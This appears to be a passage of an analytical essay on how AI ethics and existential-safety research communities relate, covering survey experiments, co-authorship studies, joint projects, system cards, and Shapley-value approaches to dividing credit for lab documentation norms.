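Researchers can test a prediction of the distraction argument. If people have a limited capacity for worry, reading about extinction should make them less concerned about bias, job losses or disinformation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then answered questions about their concerns.

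Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harm. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harm than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. This suggests that years of publicity about extinction had not persuaded the public to put it first.

Häggström describes two earlier studies with similar findings. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who first read about AI safety became more willing to support work on problems in AI ethics. Grunewald (2023) looked at several indicators and found that attention to AI ethics and resources for it grew substantially between the pause letter and the end of the year. But OpenAI had also just released GPT-4, and interest in AI was rising generally, so attention and resources might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction.

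Häggström explains how worry about existential safety can help AI ethics. If the total attention to AI is fixed, more for safety means less for ethics. But if frightening headlines bring new people to the subject, some will become interested in bias or surveillance, and both fields can gain.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that ordinary readers forget about present harm, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Survey participants can express concern about two problems without giving anything up, but a foundation that funds work on one has less money for the other. A lab preparing a release has limited staff and time, so a new test for biological weapons might well take the place of a test for bias. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying on a legislator.

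It is hard, even in principle, to tell whether existential-risk work has drawn money away from work on fairness in AI. Donors who gave hundreds of millions of dollars to reduce existential risk might otherwise have funded fairness work, but many came through effective altruism and might have chosen malaria or animal welfare instead. To measure whether one kind of work distracts a lab from the other, researchers would need to know how many staff and how much computing power the lab assigned to each kind of test over several years, and no lab publishes this.

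The claim that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms is most plausible when someone has to write a short list with legal consequences. For example, the EU Code lists four risks that companies must assess, and discrimination is not one of them. But the AI Act's definition of systemic risk gave the drafters another reason to leave it out.

### How separate is their research?

Two studies have tried to measure how separate the groups are. Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "power-seeking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442.

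The researchers classified authors by the vocabulary of their papers. Authors who used only safety terms counted as safety researchers, those who used only ethics terms counted as ethics researchers, and the rest counted as "mixed". The researchers then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the groups counts against each of them but only once in the total. For every 100 collaborations between the groups, the two lower percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

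(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This calculation reproduces the published figure exactly without counting any mixed authors, so the 83.1% evidently leaves them out, although they made up 51% of the network. The figure therefore covers only people who had already kept to one vocabulary, and it exaggerates the separation of the field as a whole. The separation among those people is still large, since only about half of their collaborations would have been within one group if they had chosen collaborators at random.

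Roytburg and Miller also reported that the links between the groups depend on very few people. A chain of co-authors connects almost any safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and the best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of the shortest chains. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the dependence is a general feature of academic networks, in which a few people write papers with many others.

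The divide looks smaller by another of their measures, the share of possible pairs of researchers who were connected within five steps. That share was 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 23.6% for two safety researchers, and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers.

The study's vocabulary is also a rough guide, because its safety terms include "jailbreaking" and "testing", so an author with no interest in extinction risk can count as a safety researcher. The study also omits preprints, where existential-safety researchers publish much of their work. Above all, people can influence each other without writing a paper together. Jeff Wu added warnings to GPT-2's public code after reading the model card paper, an influence that a map of co-authors wouldn't show.

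Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead examined how papers in each field discuss the other. For ethics, they collected all 1,775 papers published at FAccT and AIES since 2018, and for safety, 1,780 papers from journals, conferences, 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two measures. "Engagement" measured how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions, and "integration" measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The researchers treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which sorted the papers into four categories.

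| Category | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 1,690 | About 1,680 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |

Of the papers the model could process, 95.4% were disengaged. Only 59 bridged the fields, and 32 were confrontational, 26 of them from the ethics side. This fits Häggström's impression that the demands for silence came mainly from one side. But those 26 were among more than 1,700 ethics papers, so most ethics researchers took no part in the quarrel, at least in their publications.

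Disengagement is often less serious than the word suggests. About 21% of all ethics papers and 34% of safety papers mentioned the other field, but too briefly to count as engagement. A paper about a better way to detect unusual data may have no reason to discuss racial justice. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also didn't compare these fields with neighbouring ones, such as privacy and computer security, so it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusually high.

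"Radical confrontation" may also be too strong a term for what the scores measured. The category covers any paper that discusses the other field at length without combining the two, so it would include polite, careful critiques as well as hostile ones.

The method probably missed some joint work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which applies social science to safety and is the most obvious place to look for work connecting the two groups. They rechecked every paper the model had first put in one of the three small categories, but only 100 of those it had labeled disengaged. Their own scores initially agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, which makes the final check less independent.

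The few papers that bridged the two groups show where the groups have something to discuss. About 31% of these papers concerned moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. A typical bridging paper took a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, and examined whose preferences it should use. None of the bridging papers dealt with defending models against attacks.

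Ethics and safety researchers also share doubts about evaluation. Some ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and some safety researchers warned that a tool for detecting truthfulness may be detecting something else, such as the word "not". In each field, about three-quarters of the papers in the three small categories dealt with what it takes to support a claim about safety.

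### Joint work

Some of the best-known joint work came before the public quarrel of 2023. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had nearly 60 authors at about 30 organisations. Its first author was Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who had also worked on the staged release of GPT-2. The group started from a problem that both communities recognised, that outsiders could not check whether companies kept to the many principles they had published.

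The group proposed ten ways to make a company's claims verifiable. Four were institutional: outside audits, red teaming, shared records of AI incidents, and bounties for finding bias or safety faults, like those companies pay for software flaws. The other six concerned software and hardware, and included logs that let an investigator reconstruct what happened, research into how models work, and more computing power for universities.

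The proposals worked for both groups because they left open what an auditor should look for. One auditor could use a company's records to check error rates by race, while another could use them to check protection against theft. Labs have since adopted several of the proposed practices, including red teaming and outside assessment, but many of these practices were already used in computer security, so the report is unlikely to be the only cause.

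DeepMind took a different approach in *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), a list of 21 risks under six headings:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxicity
- information hazards, such as leaking private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harm from the way people interact with a model
- automation, access and environmental harm

Laura Weidinger led the 2021 paper "Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models." Her 22 co-authors included Abeba Birhane, who studies racism and other harmful content in datasets, and Geoffrey Irving, an alignment specialist. "Ethical and social risks" lists many harms besides bias, but it has no heading for loss of control. The group could agree partly because it concentrated on harm that language models were already causing or might soon cause.

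Considering the subjects together also helped the group notice conflicts between them. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. For example, a filter may remove harmless writing about gay people because the same words often appear in insults. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count that removal as an improvement.

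The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most direct attempt to give both groups a common institution. It is a nonprofit that connects experts from universities, companies, policy groups and civil society, according to Purdue University's *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Stuart Russell chairs its steering committee. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* reports that Hinton gave a keynote at its first conference, in Paris in February 2025.

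Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped write both DeepMind's list and the study of 3,555 papers, was a programme co-chair of the association's first two conferences. According to her homepage, *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*, she also sits on FAccT's steering committee and works part-time at Google DeepMind. She is one of the few people who connect the groups, so she has a personal interest in the conclusion that building bridges is worthwhile, although she and Gyevnár say that confrontation or separation can sometimes be better.

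The two groups don't necessarily work together even when they share an association. Roytburg and Miller observed that IASEAI's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Turner's more serious criticism was that the association had not kept its promise to poll its members on supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. He writes that nobody else at the 2026 conference brought up the subject with him, but that almost everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour of a statement. The interim director, Mark Nitzberg, told him that Russell would sign one for the association if two-thirds of members agreed, and would otherwise sign one in his own name. Turner paid $75 to join so that he could vote. By his account, neither statement followed, and Nitzberg stopped answering his messages.

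This account comes from one disappointed participant, and a young nonprofit may have had legal or political reasons for caution. But the disagreement between ethics and safety can't explain the silence, because people in both communities already supported limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and one of the association's working groups dealt with autonomous weapons. Turner complained that respected people would not take a risk for a position they already held, and better relations between the two fields would do little to change that.

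### Why lab documents combine more than academic papers do

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card cites *Stochastic Parrots* under one heading and Bostrom under another. Academic papers seldom give serious attention to both. The comparison is rough because nobody has scored system cards on the scale Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used, and a 60-page document has room for more subjects than a conference paper. But the documents' different purposes probably matter more than their lengths.

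An academic paper usually makes one contribution and goes to reviewers who know one field. A section on self-replicating AI does little to help a paper on biased hiring software at FAccT, and reviewers may object that it is off topic. A system card, by contrast, describes a product that can cause both kinds of harm. Its readers include regulators, journalists, customers and researchers from both communities, and any of them may complain about an omission.

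A company can also combine subjects without making the people who study them agree. Bristow and colleagues recommend that institutions assign different concerns to different teams, so that nobody has to rank the concerns before starting work. A lab can have one team test whether a model produces stereotypes and another test whether it helps with weapons, then publish both sets of results. Two teams at OpenAI may have to meet the same deadline, but they don't have to agree on a common argument as academics writing a paper together do.

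Much of the apparent cooperation in lab documents therefore resembles what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. They warn that it lets an organisation mention the other side's concerns as cover, without changing its priorities. A short section on bias may protect a company from complaints that it ignored bias, even if the results had no effect on the release.

Some lab documents address the two groups' concerns together. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that training a model to refuse requests can make bias worse in some contexts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study this kind of conflict between safeguards. A lab is well placed to find such conflicts because the same model has to satisfy every team's requirements, while an academic group may test only the safeguard it invented.

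Another drawback of separate sections is that a company can shorten one without touching the rest. Anthropic, for example, could put the bias tests for Claude Mythos Preview in an appendix and keep the tests for cyberattacks and loss of control in the main document. Bias would have been harder to treat as a separate and less urgent subject if the two teams had designed their tests together, for instance by checking whether safeguards against hacking wrongly refuse some groups of users more than others.

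## How can credit for a shared practice be divided?

A modern system card combines a format that ethics researchers devised with tests that existential-safety researchers promoted, and a company decides whether to publish it. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about who deserves the credit, perhaps because they are measuring different things or making different guesses about what the labs would have done without one of the groups.

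### Four answers

The case for crediting ethics researchers is that they devised the reporting formats that others later used. By early 2019 they had published the datasheet, the model card and an audit of commercial face classifiers, all with worked examples. OpenAI was already describing its models' faults in public when existential-safety researchers wanted to report tests for self-replication in 2023, so they could add a section to an established document, which is much easier than getting a company to publish a new one.

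Supporters of existential-safety researchers can answer that filling in a form demands little of a company unless something depends on its answers. Most model cards on Hugging Face in 2022 had no section on limitations or evaluation, and the platform hosted the models anyway. Frontier safety frameworks commit a company to act on its test results, and legislators in California and New York then wrote laws around such frameworks. If a practice is a norm only when it changes what companies do, then documentation became a norm because of the people who attached tests and consequences to it.

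Perhaps neither group made much difference. Employees pushed Google into publishing limits on weapons, security researchers already delayed disclosing flaws, and business customers wanted to know what they were buying. The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, adds evidence of a commercial motive. Ochigame interviewed Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 Microsoft paper that arguably founded research on algorithmic fairness. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising, but she said Microsoft's managers encouraged the work because the company was building a new advertising system and would profit from a service "free of regulatory problems". Companies might have found somebody to do such work regardless of who was available.

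Others think the contributions are too entangled to separate. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, their contributions can be measured by counting the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, comparing their contributions by volume would be absurd. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives a case where contributions can be compared: physicists can say whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration, because a separate law gives the size of each force.

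Credit for parts of a system card can be divided between ethics and existential-safety researchers, since a reader can tell the section on bias from the section on self-replication. Credit for the expectation that a company will publish a system card at all is harder to divide, because the two groups' contributions work in combination.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, imagine that one of them had the idea for their paper, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. They argue that nobody can say who contributed more without specifying more of what. The co-authors might feel most grateful to the person with the idea and still expect her to do the revisions, because she did so little of the work. This supports separating credit for a lab norm into origin, adoption, content and persistence,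 and counts against adding them into a single score.

### Priority, counterfactual difference and the Shapley value

Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, a convention called the priority rule. According to *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the rule takes no account of how close anyone else was, but it can help spread researchers efficiently across projects. It may still be a poor measure of influence. Several groups proposed ways of documenting data or AI systems in 2018, and being a few months ahead hardly justifies giving one of them all the credit. Priority also depends on how broadly someone describes the invention. Gebru and colleagues were early with datasheets for training data, but electronics manufacturers had published datasheets long before.

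The counterfactual method credits each contributor with whatever would be missing without them. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, shows that this can assign too little credit. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus, so by this method neither deserves any credit. The method assigns too much credit when several people are all necessary. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two votes to one. The debater and the two judges who voted for them each get credit for the whole victory, so one win is counted three times.

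The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, avoids both problems. It treats contributors as arriving one at a time and gives each the average of what their arrival adds, taken over every possible order. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected worth to a group that forms at random. The shares always add up to the total, and interchangeable contributors get equal shares, so Newton and Leibniz get half each.

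With two groups there are only two orders. Let v(E) be the value that ethics researchers would have produced alone, v(S) the value from existential-safety researchers alone, v(ES) the value from both, and v(0) the value with neither. The shares are:

Ethics share = ½ × [v(E) − v(0)] + ½ × [v(ES) − v(S)]

Safety share = ½ × [v(S) − v(0)] + ½ × [v(ES) − v(E)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a practice is worth 10 points if both groups contribute, 4 if only ethics researchers do, 2 if only existential-safety researchers do, and 0 if neither does.

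| Order of arrival | Ethics researchers add | Existential-safety researchers add |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics researchers first | 4 | 6 |
| Existential-safety researchers first | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

Under the counterfactual method, ethics researchers would get 8 points and existential-safety researchers 6, for a total of 14, which is more than the 10 points the practice is worth. Under the priority method, whichever group came first would get all 10.

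Now suppose existential-safety researchers would have achieved 4 points alone instead of 2. Ethics researchers then add only 6 points when they arrive second, and the shares become 5 and 5. The practice is still worth 10 points, and the documents and dates are the same. Only the assumption about what would have happened without ethics researchers has changed, and nobody has observed that situation.

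### Why the formula can't settle the argument

The ethics researchers' share minus the existential-safety researchers' share is v(E) − v(S), so the gap depends only on what each group would have achieved alone, not on the observed 10 points. If ethics researchers could have achieved all 10 points alone and existential-safety researchers none, the split would be 10 and 0.

Lewontin's objection also still applies. In the first example, the two groups would have achieved 4 and 2 points separately, and the remaining 4 exist only because both took part. The Shapley value splits those 4 points equally, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't measure which group did more.

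Anyone who gives most of the credit to outside causes is claiming that v(0), the value without either community, is high. Suppose that protest, security custom, customers and regulators would have produced 6 of the 10 points on their own, 8 with only ethics researchers and 7 with only existential-safety researchers. The two communities then share just 4 points, 2.5 for ethics researchers and 1.5 for existential-safety researchers. Counting employees, customers and regulators as contributors too makes the calculation much harder, because the formula then requires a value for each of the 32 combinations of five contributors, and only one of those combinations has happened.

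The shares also depend on how people are grouped. If a practice is worthless without both communities, each gets half the credit. But if Microsoft's and Google's ethics researchers count as separate contributors and both are indispensable, each of the three groups gets a third, so ethics researchers get two-thirds in total. Sempere gives a similar example about a charity that reminds people to use a government's vaccination service. The charity's share falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when the government counts as ten agencies instead of one.

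This method could give labs a large share of the credit. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has one job and three equally good applicants, and it gets 75% of the credit for the work because it is the only participant that can't be replaced. By the same reasoning, if a lab in 2018 could have chosen any of four equally suitable forms of documentation, it would get 80% of the credit for using one, and each proposal would get 5%. The real proposals were less interchangeable because they didn't all describe the same thing.

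The points also depend on the values of the person assigning them. An ethics researcher might give 8 points to a system card with thorough bias results and no test for biological weapons, while an existential-safety researcher might give it 3. They could agree on what would have happened without each group and still calculate different shares of credit.

Even correct shares wouldn't show a donor which community to fund next. Philosophy Now describes a puzzle in which four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save 50 other lives alone. Her share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, but she should still join it, because if she leaves to save the 50, the 100 will die. A donor should likewise ask what the extra money would change.

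### Evidence that could narrow the counterfactual

A lab's internal records would probably help most in dividing credit. Drafts and emails could show whether staff had proposed a model card before they read about one, or whether anyone had argued for publishing nothing. Google's draft charter from 2017 would show whether the company was considering a limit on weapons before the Maven protest.

Internal records can also show that a named contributor had little influence. The Intercept quotes emails about the Partnership on AI, which the MIT Media Lab had joined. In late 2018 the Partnership prepared a statement for California's Judicial Council on software that helps decide whether to jail people before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using such software at all. One of them objected that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final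 version acknowledged that many experts opposed detaining anyone based on a score alone, but it still set out minimum requirements for using the software. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab remained a member. Someone who had only the membership list might credit the lab's researchers with a policy they had opposed.

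Interviews can uncover motives that don't appear in research papers, as Dwork's did. But people forget, and they tend to remember their own part best. Interviewers might learn more by asking who opposed a practice, and what the company would have done instead, than by asking who inspired it. They would also need to speak to former employees, since current ones may not feel free to talk.

Ochigame lists controversies and announcements at five companies. If bad publicity caused the announcements, each should have come after a controversy. Comparing the dates tests this without relying on anyone's memory.

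| Company | Controversy in 2018 | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June, contract with US immigration enforcement | January 2018, ethical principles |
| Facebook | March, misuse of private data by a political firm | May 2018, ethical commitment and a tool to look for bias |
| Google | March, Pentagon contract | June 2018, responsible practices |
| IBM | September, secret work with New York police | September 2018, a tool to check for bias |
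| Amazon | May, sale of facial recognition to police | March 2019, joint funding of fairness research |

Facebook, Google and Amazon fit this pattern. Microsoft does not, because it published its principles five months before its own controversy. IBM probably doesn't either, since its engineers are unlikely to have built a software tool within a few weeks. Microsoft and IBM may still have reacted to trouble at their rivals, so the table can't rule out publicity as a cause. But it suggests that some fairness work was under way before the companies needed it to defend themselves.

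A better comparison would include labs that had no contact with either community, but both communities had people inside the leading companies from early on. As Lewontin's essay explains, comparing members of a population shows what accounts for the differences between them, but not what each of them needed. If every large lab employed ethics researchers, comparing those labs would show no effect from employing them, even if none would have published a model card without them.

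Other industries give a rough idea of what companies do under commercial and legal pressure alone. Electronics engineers can't design a circuit without datasheets, so manufacturers supply them. But a company could install a face classifier without knowing which people it worked poorly for. Commercial pressure might eventually have led companies to produce some kind of model documentation, but there is little sign that they were about to report results separately for different groups of people.

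AI labs started to document their models without the kind of law or disaster that pushed drug companies to change, which is modest evidence that researchers made a difference. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay against relying on outside tests of AI models, recalled that American law did not make companies prove their drugs were both safe and effective until 1962. Earlier laws and public outcry over a disaster made this possible. A fair comparison would also have to include industries that never developed such documents, because looking only at electronics and medicine makes documentation seem inevitable.

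### Biases in the record

The surviving evidence favours people who write papers. A company's researchers normally cite a paper when they borrow from it, but have no similar custom for a petition, a customer's complaint or a lawyer's warning. The record therefore probably exaggerates ethics researchers' influence compared with that of employees and regulators. It may also understate the influence of existential-safety researchers, which often came through jobs, grants and private meetings. Roytburg and Miller measured contact between the two fields by co-authorship instead of citations, partly because citations are an imperfect sign of how researchers received an idea.

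Fame also distorts the record of who contributed. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell became much better known after they left Google, and Dario Amodei after he co-founded Anthropic, so later writers are more likely to mention them than their co-authors or lesser-known people with similar ideas. Evidence from before they became famous is more reliable. Jeff Wu's note crediting the model card paper dates from early 2019, nearly two years before Gebru's departure made headlines, so the publicity can't explain it.

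Companies also have reasons to prefer one history to another. A company looks better, and is less likely to encourage further protest, if its executives say it adopted its principles out of conviction than if they admit giving in to staff. Google may be right that work on its principles began in 2017, but that is also the more flattering date.

Crediting academics can also be flattering. Parviainen, in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies buy ethics from university labs. In such a market, a company gains respectability by naming academics, whether or not they changed its plans. Academics have little reason to correct a company that gives them too much credit, because a reputation for influencing industry can help them win grants.

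### "Ethics washing" and "safetywashing"

Dividing up 10 points of value assumes that the practice did some good. Critics of both communities have questioned this.

"Ethics washing" means trying to appear ethical, often to avoid regulation. In The Intercept, Ochigame argued that companies tolerate voluntary principles, or mild laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. Research on bias helps them argue for adjustments. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities passed strict bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for less restrictive laws that would require steps such as bias tests. This objection applies even to a bias audit that works perfectly, because a face recognition system that makes fewer mistakes may be more useful for surveillance.

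Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that ethics washing is a growing problem but thinks some critics have overreacted by treating ethics as if it were only company boards and codes. Bietti points out that moral philosophy can also be used to question whether companies should regulate themselves at all. Ochigame likewise accepted that some of the research was useful and that Dwork's intentions were honest. The four bans show that the industry's enthusiasm for fairness didn't always prevent stricter laws, though nobody knows how many more cities would have acted without that enthusiasm.

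Ethics washing could make the total Shapley value negative. Suppose the labs' voluntary practices are worth 10 points, but without them legislators would have passed a law worth 12. The two communities would then share a loss of 2 points. The accusation of ethics washing therefore depends on v(0), the same unknown number that determines how much credit belongs to outside causes.

Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, proposed the word "safetywashing" for companies and projects that exaggerate how much they do for AI safety. *Beware safety-washing* compares this with greenwashing, in which companies mislead customers into thinking their products are good for the environment. The problem can also affect research, because many safety tests mostly track a model's general ability. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend safety goals that researchers can measure separately from that ability.

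One of the creators of "X-Risk Sheets" replied to Scholl by proposing that researchers who claim their work reduces existential risk fill in the sheet, a questionnaire much like a model card, and include it in their paper. This could make empty claims easier to notice, but the model cards on Hugging Face show that authors readily skip the difficult sections.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, whose author advises the campaign group ControlAI, makes a more basic objection to dangerous-capability tests. It argues that if an AI system might kill everyone, its developer should have to prove that it won't, whereas relying on outside evaluators lets development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The author also argues that these tests are of little use without laws that require action on the results, and that they have drawn money and people away from campaigning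 for such laws.

Commenters replied that several such laws now exist, that evaluators helped get them passed, and that legislators find it easier to require tests when someone already knows how to run them. This is a good answer to the claim that testing and regulation compete, but it doesn't fully answer the point about the burden of proof, because the UK's AI Security Institute itself says its evaluations aren't meant to declare any system safe. A legislature could still put the burden on developers and accept outside tests as part of their evidence.

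Whether an empty norm should count against the people who proposed it depends partly on who removed its substance. Mitchell and colleagues asked for results by group, so a company that publishes only an average is responsible for that omission. But they also let developers leave out most details of proprietary training data. METR described responsible scaling policies as a first step that concerned labs could take themselves, and the labs then wrote their own thresholds. These compromises may have been necessary to get any company to take part, but the people who proposed the practices chose to make them and should take some of the blame for the results.

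Blame, however, doesn't have to be measured the same way as credit. Baron and colleagues describe two directors of a bankrupt company. One lost it a million dollars through the mild carelessness common among directors, and the other lost it $100,000 through gross negligence. The second director may well deserve more of the blame despite losing less money. Similarly, a company that knowingly publishes an empty model card may deserve more blame than the researchers who left a gap in the template, even if the gap did more harm overall.

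A company also can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors publish empty cards too. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, when a single copy is enough to do all the damage. The counterfactual method assigns no blame to any of them, because the damage would have been the same without any one person's release, while the Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the blame.
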